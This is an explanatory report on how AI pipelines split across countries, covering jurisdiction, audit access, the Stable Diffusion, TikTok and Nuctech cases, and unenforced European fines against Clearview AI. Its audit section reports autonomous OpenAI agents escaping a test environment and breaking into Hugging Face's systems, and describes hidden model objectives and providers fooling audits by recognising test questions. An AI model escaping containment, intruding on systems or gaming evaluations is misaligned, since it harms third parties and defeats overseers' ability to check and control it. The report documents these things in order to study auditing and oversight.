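# Splitting an AI pipeline across countries, and what regulators can do about it

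## What is an AI pipeline, and which countries can regulate each part of it?

An AI pipeline is the series of steps that make and run an AI system: collecting data, training a model on it, running the model on servers (hosting, or inference) and making it available to users (deployment). Few organisations do all of this alone, and the work often crosses borders. A company can gather data in one country, train the model in a second, host it in a third and sell it in a fourth. Each of the four governments can then regulate only part of the system.

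In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers and ran automated searches over more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and company blogs to work out who supplied what to whom. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping the ones that rarely appear. The real network is denser, because these sources don't cover private deals. They worry that responsibility fragments when many organisations build a system together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that nobody in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

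### The steps, and how easily each one moves

Data collection means copying data onto a disk, either by running programs that visit web pages or by buying someone's records. It can take little equipment. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built a public collection of captioned pictures from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They picked out links to captioned images, downloaded the pictures with about 300 small rented machines that had one gigabyte of memory each, and used an existing model to remove pairs in which the caption and picture did not match. This left 5.85 billion of some 50 billion images. All of this work can be done in any country, but the people in the pictures and the photographers who own the rights remain in their home countries, which have laws about both.

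The next step is labelling, which means telling the training software what each example shows, or which of two answers is better. Specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor supply this work. Labellers need a screen and an internet connection, so the work can be done wherever suitable workers are available at the right price. Sometimes no labellers are needed. Schuhmann and colleagues, for example, used the short image descriptions that website owners had already written for blind visitors' screen readers.

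During training, software runs through the data repeatedly, each time adjusting the model's parameters (its weights, the numbers that determine what it does) until the output fits. For a large model, this takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to match. The data centre that houses them is hard to move, but customers can be far away, because remote access lets them use its computing power over the internet without possessing the chips. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, picks a "region" from a list, and that choice determines where the machines physically are, according to evidence in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023). A developer may therefore be able to start a new training run abroad just by selecting a different region. Moving a run that is already under way is harder,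 because the developer has to copy the data across and find as many free chips in the new location.

Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adapts a finished model to some purpose. It is often done by a different developer in another country. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the awkward question of how EU regulators should treat an unrelated developer who fine-tunes a model for a local use if the model's original training broke EU privacy law but that developer never handled the original data.

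Hosting is even easier to move, because a trained model is a file. The same paper says developers can move models across jurisdictions "trivially". The host needs chips and electricity, but running one copy of a model takes far less of both than training it did, and a distant server adds only a little delay for the user. Some models need no host. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a small one will work on a good home computer.

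The remaining step, deployment, is the hardest to move at the user's end. A seller can operate from any country, but it can't relocate its customers or the people its system scores or judges. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), by the audit firm Eticas, describes a model that a Latin American government used to rank children by their risk of harm, drawing on records of 3.9 million children. An academic centre on another continent had helped to develop the model, but the children and the caseworkers who acted on the scores were all in one country.

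### Legal reach and enforcement power

A country's legal reach is the range of people and conduct it claims its law covers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the grounds for legal reach that matter for data centres, following the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a standard American summary of the rules. The most common ground is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the country where a firm is headquartered can regulate what the firm does at data centres abroad.

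The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data handled in connection with an establishment in the EU, meaning a lasting office or subsidiary, even if the servers are elsewhere. It also covers companies with no European office that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Under the EU's AI Act, the market where a product is made available matters more than where its data came from. Many of the Act's duties begin when a product is first made available in the EU, which the Act calls "placing on the market". *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that using African data to develop or test a system does not by itself make the Act apply.

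A country can also claim jurisdiction over technology that originated there, and the United States relies heavily on this ground. Its export rules apply to advanced chips abroad because of the American technology in them. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) notes that such controls create legal risk for cloud companies as well as developers. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, assesses a country's computing power by how much of it is on the country's territory, and by the nationalities of the data centre's owner and the chip vendor. The location, owner and vendor often involve different countries. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in India for a French developer with German users, then India, the United States, France, Germany and the EU all have some claim to regulate the pipeline. Splitting a pipeline therefore seldom puts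 it outside every country's law. More often, it gives more governments a claim but leaves each with less control.

Grip here means enforcement power, a country's practical ability to inspect, compel, fine or stop someone. Richardson and colleagues distinguish this from legal reach, noting that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre "does not necessarily gain control" of it. A regulator can search an office in its own capital, freeze a local bank account or order a local data centre to hand over its logs. Abroad, it usually needs a foreign authority to do these things for it, or a company that complies because it has enough to lose in the regulator's country. The EU can often count on companies to comply because few want to give up its market, but a small country often cannot. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that a country with none of the computing power, none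 of the documents and a small share of the provider's sales may have nobody it can usefully make demands of.

Conversely, a country may be able to enforce its laws against a company but have no law that covers what the company did elsewhere. Copyright is the standard example, since British copyright protects works only against acts in the United Kingdom.

The nationality of data centre operators gives the United States unusual reach and power. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. The data come from public announcements and end in 2024. The researchers could not identify operators for projects worth 36% of the total, so the American share may well be higher.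 A government that builds a data centre at home to gain control gets less control than it hoped for if it hires an American firm to run it.

### An example: Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is an image generator released in August 2022. Its pipeline is unusually well documented because the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the British company most closely associated with the model, and the case put much of the history on record.

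The pictures came through LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, whose LAION-5B collection is described above. Both sides in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) agreed that every version of the model was trained on parts of that collection. Academics at the universities of Munich and Heidelberg, including Robin Rombach, designed the model with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. Stability, incorporated in England in 2019, provided the computing power, a cluster of chips rented from AWS in the United States. In 2022 it gave Rombach and a colleague, who both lived outside the UK, access to the cluster over the internet. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that the first contact was in late May and that the colleague was Esser.

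CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' own data sheet, lists 256 Nvidia A100 chips, 150,000 hours of chip time (about three and a half weeks across all 256 chips) and the AWS region "US-east". LAION-5B contains links and captions rather than pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures again. By Stability's account, the training process saved copies in Amazon's storage and then made temporary copies in the chips' memory. So although the dataset was German, much of the copying happened where the model was trained.

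CompVis, the Munich research group, published the first version on its own pages at GitHub and Hugging Face, two American sites for sharing code and models. Stability announced the release, linked to those pages and offered the model through DreamStudio, a paid web service on servers outside the UK. The court found that Stability had collaborated on the project and funded it, but was not responsible for the release on the CompVis pages. Stability was responsible for the release of version 2.0, which it published itself in November 2022. By then Rombach worked for Stability but still lived in Germany.

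The model was very probably trained in the United States, though no court has established this. The model card and Stability's evidence agree on the location, but both come from people involved in the project. In 2023 the judge declined to throw out the claim that some of the work had happened in Britain. *Getty Images UK claims against Stability AI to proceed to full trial* (Headdon and Hulstein, 2024) lists what troubled her, including interviews suggesting that staff in the UK had worked on the model and unexplained data transfers from AWS in the United States to London. The law firm Reed Smith reports that Getty had no access to the facts that would have settled the matter. Getty later accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and the 2025 judgment makes no finding on where the training took place.

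The table below is inferred from these facts about who had people, companies or machines within reach. It does not list actual investigations.

| Step | Where it happened | Who could inspect or stop it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | LAION in Hamburg, with rented cloud machines | German courts and privacy regulators, through LAION |
| Model design | Universities in Munich and Heidelberg | German authorities, through the universities |
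| Training, first version | AWS, eastern United States | US authorities, through Amazon; British ones could ask Stability for its account records |
| Release of the weights | CompVis pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | German authorities, through CompVis; US ones, through the two sites |
| Hosted service (DreamStudio) | Servers outside the UK | British authorities, through Stability; the country with the servers |
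| Downloaded copies | Users' own computers, worldwide | Each user's own country, one machine at a time |

German courts have ruled on the dataset step. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for using one of his pictures. He lost in September 2024, and the Hamburg appeal court dismissed his appeal in December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*). Kneschke had an organisation to sue because LAION had a registered address in Hamburg. The last row of the table is the opposite case. By October 2022, users had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times, by Stability's count, and no authority anywhere could have recalled those copies.

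### A split pipeline is not evidence of evasion

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under the more lenient of several sets of rules. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) gave an early account of how this might work in AI. In its example, a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm, using data from a country with weak privacy law, in a data centre it leases in Brazil, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum compares this to offshore finance and to shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape costly safety and labour rules.

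The company in that story is invented, and the comparison with shipping is imperfect. A ship can change its flag on paper, but a large training run needs a building full of scarce chips, and not many countries have one to rent. Nussbaum also grants that in 2023 the most capable systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, from March 2026, warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work elsewhere, but it names no developer that has. The incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular company has acted on it.

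There are many ordinary reasons to split a pipeline. Cen and colleagues attribute supply chains to specialisation, since a firm that only labels data or only runs servers gets better at it than a developer doing everything in-house. Price matters too, even on a small scale, and Schuhmann and colleagues chose their one-gigabyte machines to save money. Another reason is the location of inputs. Brookings (2026) finds choke points in energy, chips, data and talent, among other things, and recommends that countries manage their dependence on one another through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. The United States has an estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to a Synergy Research Group figure cited by Richardson and colleagues. A developer in most other countries who needs several hundred chips at short notice will quite likely rent them from an American company, regardless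 of local law.

Stable Diffusion fits that description fairly well. The academics had a promising design but needed more computing power, and Stability had some to give away. Stability had secured its American cluster in November 2021, about six months before Mostaque says he first heard from Rombach, so it can hardly have picked the location with this model in mind. It may still have liked American law when it signed the contract, but the dates don't show whether it did.

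## Why does splitting a pipeline make an audit harder?

An AI audit is an independent check of a system or the company behind it. Some audit questions are about how the system behaves now, such as whether it treats men and women alike, and an auditor can largely answer them by using the system. Others are about the past, such as which data the developer copied, how much training it did and who approved the release. The evidence for these is in files, machines and people's memories, which are spread across countries when the pipeline is split.

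### What an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what auditors of the most advanced AI developers would have to see. The table sorts the main kinds of evidence by what each can prove.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and records of their sources | Whether particular pictures, texts or personal records went in, and how the developer got them | Whether the developer handed over the whole set |
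| Training logs and records of chip use | When and on what scale training took place | What the model learned |
| Model weights | Abilities or aims that ordinary use does not reveal; whether two copies are the same model | Usually, where the data came from |
| The running system | How it treats users today, with its filters and instructions in place | How the developer made it, and how it will behave after the next update |
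| Staff | Who decided what, and whether anyone followed the written procedures | Whatever they did not see or will not admit |

An auditor can learn more from a pipeline's records by comparing them. For example, to check whether a developer has declared all its training runs, an auditor can add up the chip time that the declared runs needed and compare it with the total that the data centres recorded. A large gap suggests an undeclared run. But the developer keeps the list of runs at its headquarters, while a cloud company in another country may hold the chip records.

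Brundage and colleagues grade audits in four levels. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks or months querying the system and reading a limited set of internal documents, at a very rough cost of $300,000 to $600,000. The team can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it relies on the company's word for most other things and would miss an undisclosed training run. The next level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. It adds samples of the training logs, part of the training data, records of chip use and interviews with staff, which should be enough to expose carelessness but not a sophisticated fraud. Only the upper two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and neither was technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026. An auditor who can reach only the country where a system is on sale will struggle to get past the lowest level.

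### What querying a model can't settle

Researchers call access "black-box" when an auditor can only query the model, and "white-box" when the auditor can also inspect its weights and internal calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, data, documentation and internal test results. It argues that either white-box or outside-the-box access allows far closer scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

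How much the deeper access helps depends on the audit question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, each answering an audit question from the information it was given. They varied the number of queries, the size of the network and how much of the model's internals it could see. When the task was to estimate how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people, more queries and a bigger network helped more than access to the internals. That access was decisive in a second task, where the developer sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In a third task, which was to spot lies told by four large language models, seeing just one internal layer gave most of the benefit.

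The classifiers were tiny, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to commercial systems, but the pattern makes sense. A regulator can test a foreign system for discrimination reasonably well remotely if the answers it receives are genuine, but it needs to see more of the system to check that they are. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

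A distant auditor may not know which model they are testing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly replace the model it advertises with another, and could defeat checks by recognising test questions or mixing answers from both models. Outside tests catch some of this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a statistical test for compressed, fine-tuned or replaced models and tries it on three commercial services. But tests of this kind compare the service with a genuine copy of the model. If the model is closed, the auditor has to obtain the weights or trust the developer to supply a reference. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still considers methods that rely only on outputs fragile against realistic substitution.

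It is even harder for outsiders to establish what data a model was trained on. If they suspect that it learned from particular pictures, they can run a membership inference test, which looks for signs that the model is unusually familiar with them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a positive result means little unless one knows how often the test comes out positive for a model that never saw the pictures. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model trained without them, and outsiders neither know the rest of the training set nor can afford to retrain on it. Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of proof: planting unique decoy items in the data, watermarking the data, or getting the model to reproduce the material. The first two have to be set up before training, and the third works only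 if the model has memorised the material. In all other cases, an auditor needs the developer's records.

### What a border adds

An audit can be shallow even when it crosses no border and involves a single company that is willing to let investigators in. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

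In a split pipeline, each contractor knows only its own step. A labelling firm can hand over the instructions it received. A cloud company knows who rented its chips and for how long, but often not what the customer did with them. A host can show the file it runs without knowing how it was made. A regulator that questions the one contractor on its territory may therefore get honest answers and still learn little about the system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. For example, the public version of a model may be well controlled while a riskier variant runs in a customer's data centre. Parts that are safe on their own can also make an unsafe system, as when a model that behaves well in conversation is given tools and long tasks. Brundage and colleagues have a single company in mind, whose management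 could at least order every department to cooperate, but nobody has that authority over separate firms in four countries.

Inspectors generally have no powers abroad, so they often have to ask a local subsidiary for records that it may not have. The best current test of this comes from outside AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is investigating Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, over foreign subsidies. In April 2024, inspectors went to Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for work email accounts held on the group's servers in China (Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*). Nuctech refused, arguing that the Commission could not compel a subsidiary to produce documents from outside the EU, that the subsidiaries had no access to them, and that Chinese law forbade handing them over (Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held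 by Foreign Companies* (2024)).

In an interim ruling, the president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend the demand. The Commission's investigative powers, according to the president's reasoning as summarised by Freshfields, another law firm, extend to data on foreign servers if the conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. According to VBB (2026), the firm that represented Nuctech, the main case was heard in April 2026 and concerns 21 mailboxes and whether files on a parent company's server count as "accessible" to the subsidiary under inspection. Nuctech's lawyers also defended a company's freedom to structure its own IT systems (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). If that argument succeeds, a group's choice of where to keep its records will partly determine what European inspectors can see.

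### Laws that forbid disclosure

A blocking statute is a law that forbids handing data or documents to foreign authorities without permission. France has had one since 1968, and China's are broader. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in China unless the competent Chinese authority approves (Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025)). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Together, the two articles let Chinese authorities decide which data stored in China a foreign regulator can see. Their wording does not obviously cover a private auditor hired by the company itself, though China's other restrictions on exporting data might.

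Companies invoke these rules against regulators as well as courts. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reports that Nuctech cited the Data Security Law when it refused the Commission. The Chinese government has since gone further, issuing regulations on countering foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction on 13 April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as mostly consolidating and selectively expanding tools built up since 2020. On 15 May the Ministry of Justice applied the regulations to the Commission's cross-border measures in the Nuctech case. Its order, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*, prohibits any organisation or individual from carrying out the measures or helping to do so. Nuctech, which had argued that it needed permission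 to comply, is now forbidden to comply.

Trade agreements protect a narrower target, source code, which is the human-written text of a program. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (2020 text) bars each government from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting another member's software be imported, sold or used. The article still lets a regulator or court require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure. So a Canadian regulator investigating a particular American product can ask for its code, but a rule that every developer must file its code before selling would probably breach the agreement. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade pact among mainly Pacific countries, has no exception for investigations, but it covers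 only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure.

These clauses matter less for AI than they might seem to. Training data, chip records and staff interviews are not source code. Whether model weights count is unsettled, because they are numbers produced by training and don't fit neatly under either "source code" or "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The clauses also cover only companies from member countries, so they don't protect a Chinese developer selling in Canada.

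### TikTok's data in China

The fullest public example of an audit across borders is the Irish inquiry into TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The inquiry concerned users' data rather than a model, but the operation was split across countries much as an AI pipeline can be. The users were in Europe, the responsible company was in Ireland, the servers were in Singapore and the United States, and some of the staff who could read the data were in China.

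Ireland's data protection authority opened the inquiry in September 2021. TikTok told it that no European user data was stored on servers in China and that staff there only had remote access. The storage location mattered because TikTok's own assessment accepted that parts of Chinese law fall short of EU standards, but TikTok argued that the Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data stored outside the country. The Data Protection Commission (2025) answered that remote access still meant processing the data on computers in China. It found that TikTok had failed to show that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and that its 2021 privacy policy should have named China. It fined the company €530 million, €485 million for the first failure and €45 million for the second, and ordered it to suspend the transfers.

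In February 2025, the regulator sent its draft decision to other European authorities. In April, TikTok corrected its evidence, saying it had discovered in February that a limited amount of European data had been on servers in China and that it had since deleted the data (Data Protection Commission). The regulator issued its decision on remote access at the end of April, recording its "deep concern" about the inaccurate information. In July it opened a second inquiry, which has included an on-site inspection at TikTok's offices (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

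A well-resourced regulator, with TikTok's European headquarters in its own city, investigated for more than three and a half years without uncovering the storage, and learned of it only because TikTok disclosed it. TikTok presented the problem as its own late discovery, and it may well have been, since a large company can easily lose track of where copies of its data end up. Even a sincere statement can be wrong, and questioning the same company more closely may not reveal the error, so someone has to inspect the servers, or records the company did not prepare for the audit.

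On 3 June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld both breaches. It held that a regulator need not examine foreign law itself, because the company has to demonstrate that the data are protected, and a gap in the company's own assessment is enough to show a breach (Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026)). But the court set aside the corrective orders and sent them back for reconsideration, because the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. The transfers had continued throughout the appeal and could go on while the regulator reconsidered the ban. In July the size of the fine was also still undecided, and the EU's highest court was expected to give guidance on it (Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*).

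### Documents as the price of market access

A regulator that can't fetch documents from abroad can still tell the company to produce them or stay out of the market. The High Court's view of the burden of proof makes this easier in Europe, because missing evidence then counts against the company. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that private auditors draw an adverse conclusion when they are refused access without justification.

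This works best before a launch, when delay costs the company money. ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for users, went live in the EU in July 2025. Before then, according to McCann FitzGerald, the Irish regulator reviewed OpenAI's data protection assessment for the feature, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer information for users. The records were OpenAI's own, and no foreign government appears to have objected to their release. The size of the EU market also gave the regulator leverage that a small country would lack on its own, and the Commission has its own powers to evaluate general-purpose models.

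Fines are a weaker threat when the company's home government forbids disclosure. Under the foreign subsidies rules, the Commission can fine a company that obstructs an inspection up to 1% of its annual turnover and add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay (Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*). A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* warned that companies in Nuctech's position may have to seek exemptions from the Chinese authorities or risk sanctions under both EU and Chinese law. A company with most of its staff and sales in China will probably defy the Commission, which could then fine it but still wouldn't have the mailboxes.

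A regulator also cannot use market access to pressure a contractor that sells nothing in its country, such as a labelling firm or a data broker two steps up the supply chain. The developer can use its contracts to secure the contractor's records, but only if it thinks of this before the work starts. Even then, the regulator sees only the documents the company chose to provide. TikTok had strong reasons to keep its European market and answered the regulator's questions for years, yet its account of where the data were held was wrong. Demanding documents helps most when the regulator can check them against something the company does not control, such as a cloud provider's logs or a foreign authority's findings in a joint investigation.

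## Why have European fines against Clearview AI gone unpaid?

Regulators cannot put pressure on a company by closing a market where it does not want to sell. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, collects photographs of Europeans but has no establishment in the EU and says it serves only agencies elsewhere. European data protection authorities have been fining it since 2022. The case is the main test of whether privacy law can control data collection from abroad.

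Clearview runs a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and converts each face into a set of numbers describing the geometry of its features. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. According to *In re: Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, and political and religious affiliations. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a ruling by Britain's Upper Tribunal, puts the database at tens of billions of images and describes the customers as organisations working in national security and criminal law enforcement.

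### The fines and Clearview's answers

| Country | Date | Penalty or order | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Fine of about £7.5 million and an enforcement notice | Appealed; the case continues |
| France | 2022, then May 2023 | Fine of €20 million, then a further fine for not paying it | Said it had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it |
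| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | Fine of €30.5 million, four orders, and up to €5.1 million more for continued violations | Filed no objection, but called the decision unlawful and unenforceable |

*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the British date and amount. Fortune (2024) covers the French history and also mentions a fine in Italy. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the UK and three EU countries had together fined Clearview more than $50 million before the Dutch decision. The Dutch regulator saw no sign that these fines had changed Clearview's practices.

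The Dutch inquiry began in March 2023, after three people complained about how Clearview had handled their requests to see their data. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the four orders effectively require Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU. Clearview told the regulator that it worked only for intelligence and investigation services outside the EU. Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chairman, replied, "That's bad enough." Because Clearview did not object to the decision, it can no longer appeal the fine, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, the company complained of a lack of due process.

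The British fine is unpaid because it is still in dispute, and it may never fall due. The Dutch fine can no longer be appealed, but Clearview has not paid it because it rejects the fine outright.

### Why a fine is hard to collect in the United States

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has commissioned legal studies of this problem. It published one, *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations*, in April 2023. A later one, *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), concentrates on the United States and examines how a European authority could collect a fine there. Both studies give their authors' views, not necessarily the Board's.

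To collect a fine, an authority would normally start with the company's local assets, but Clearview appears to have none in Europe. The GDPR requires foreign companies to appoint an authorised representative in the EU so that regulators have a local point of contact, but a company can ignore that duty too. Kastlová gives the example of Locatefamily.com, which the Dutch authority fined €525,000 for having no representative. The authority then faced the problem of collecting that fine abroad.

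The authority can't seize property in New York, because international law forbids a state from carrying out official acts in another state without that state's consent. The GDPR also limits each authority's powers to its own country. The authority can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator, for help. The FTC has cooperation agreements with the Dutch and Irish authorities, but these are voluntary and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit.

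That leaves the American courts, which can make a foreign judgment enforceable locally. The rules are mostly state law. Clearview is a Delaware company with its headquarters in New York, and both states have adopted the 2005 version of the Uniform Foreign Money-Judgments Recognition Act, a model law for state legislatures. The Act applies to final, conclusive and enforceable judgments for a sum of money, which American courts are generally willing to recognise, but section 3(b) excludes those for taxes and for "a fine or other penalty".

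Courts decide whether a judgment is a penalty by looking at its purpose. Under *Huntington v. Attrill*, an 1892 US Supreme Court case, the test is whether the judgment punishes an offence against the public or compensates an injured person, regardless of whether the underlying law is criminal or civil. Kastlová concludes that a GDPR fine is clearly punitive, and that a European court's confirmation of the fine would not change this.

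The rule rests on the idea that one country does not enforce another's public laws, and implies no judgment on European privacy law. According to the leading English textbook, English courts follow the same rule, so an American regulator trying to collect a fine in London would probably be refused too.

The Act's saving clause still lets a court recognise a judgment outside the Act on grounds of comity, meaning respect for another country's legal acts. Kastlová knows of no case in which an American court has recognised a foreign penalty this way. In the nearest useful precedent, an Arizona court in 2001 recognised a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000 in costs that the Alberta Securities Commission had incurred investigating a fraud. The commission had imposed no penalty. A European authority might conceivably recover its investigation costs on the same reasoning, but they would be a small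 part of the €30.5 million fine.

A treaty could override all this, but none applies. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on civil and commercial judgments, and has no agreement with the EU on recognising privacy penalties. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an arrangement for transferring personal data, covers only American organisations that sign up to it. American agencies largely enforce the framework, but it gives them no role in collecting European fines.

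Kastlová therefore considers the fines unenforceable in the United States "with very high probability". The courts have hardly tested this prediction, since requests to recognise a foreign regulator's decision are extremely rare.

Clearview may also be unable to pay. According to the Seventh Circuit, a retired judge who mediated an American lawsuit against the company attested that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The Dutch fine alone was worth about $33.5 million, and it and the earlier European fines total more than $80 million. That is more than a third of Clearview's value, which the claimants' lawyers put at $225 million in January 2024. Even with a treaty, regulators might have recovered only part of the money.

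### The British appeal

The litigation in Britain is about jurisdiction. In 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, fined Clearview and issued an enforcement notice under both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR. Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and the First-tier Tribunal addressed that question first.

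In October 2023, the tribunal ruled for Clearview. According to 11KBW (2025), barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case, it found that the company was within the law's territorial scope but its activities were outside the material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the tribunal based this on Clearview's clients being foreign governments, whose activities European law does not govern.

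The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion from material scope covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control for themselves, which was neither side's reading. On that reading, a private company does not benefit just because its work overlaps with that of foreign police. The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

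The more important holding for AI pipelines concerns the GDPR's territorial reach. Article 3(2)(b) covers a company with no local establishment if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. Clearview argued that it monitors nobody. The Upper Tribunal held that "monitoring" includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to later profiling, even if no human is watching and another organisation does the profiling. It also held that the article covers a company whose processing is related to someone else's monitoring.

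Without that second holding, dividing the work between organisations could leave the regulator in the country where people are being monitored with no one to pursue. Suppose one company only gathers and indexes photographs, while a police force in another country uses the index to identify and follow people. If the law covered only the organisation doing the monitoring, the company could say that it was not monitoring anyone, and the police force could claim immunity as part of a foreign state. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, the law also covers the company, because its customer uses the index to monitor people.

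The ruling covers foreign companies that collect data only if the processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour. LAION also gathered billions of images, but training an image generator such as Stable Diffusion does not obviously involve monitoring anyone. Courts in the EU also don't have to follow a British tribunal, although it was interpreting the same words.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal, as Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reported in March, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. No ruling had been reported by early December. Rijo sets out the three issues using the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on the ICO's side:

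- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK;
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients;
- whether, if only the clients monitor, their status as foreign states takes Clearview's processing outside the law.

According to Privacy International, the appeal fails if Clearview loses on the first issue, because the company claims no immunity for its own activities. If Clearview wins on the first issue but loses on the other two, the court will have confirmed the rule about monitoring by someone else. If the ICO wins, the case will go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. More than four years after the fine, no British court or tribunal has ruled on either question.

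### How good are Clearview's arguments?

Clearview AI replied to France that it had no clients or premises there. This is a weak argument that the GDPR doesn't apply, since the law can apply without either, but it explains much better why France could not collect the fine.

The argument about foreign states is more serious. The ICO has no authority over American police, yet an order to delete photographs would limit what they can search for. Clearview argued that interfering with such "quintessentially state functions" would offend against comity. Privacy International answers that only states can claim immunity, not their private contractors. That is probably the better legal answer, since otherwise any company could avoid privacy law by selling only to foreign governments. But the order would still affect those governments, and Clearview also argues that it could put the company out of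 business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A photograph of a face seldom shows where the person lives, so Clearview probably could not easily delete only those of UK residents.

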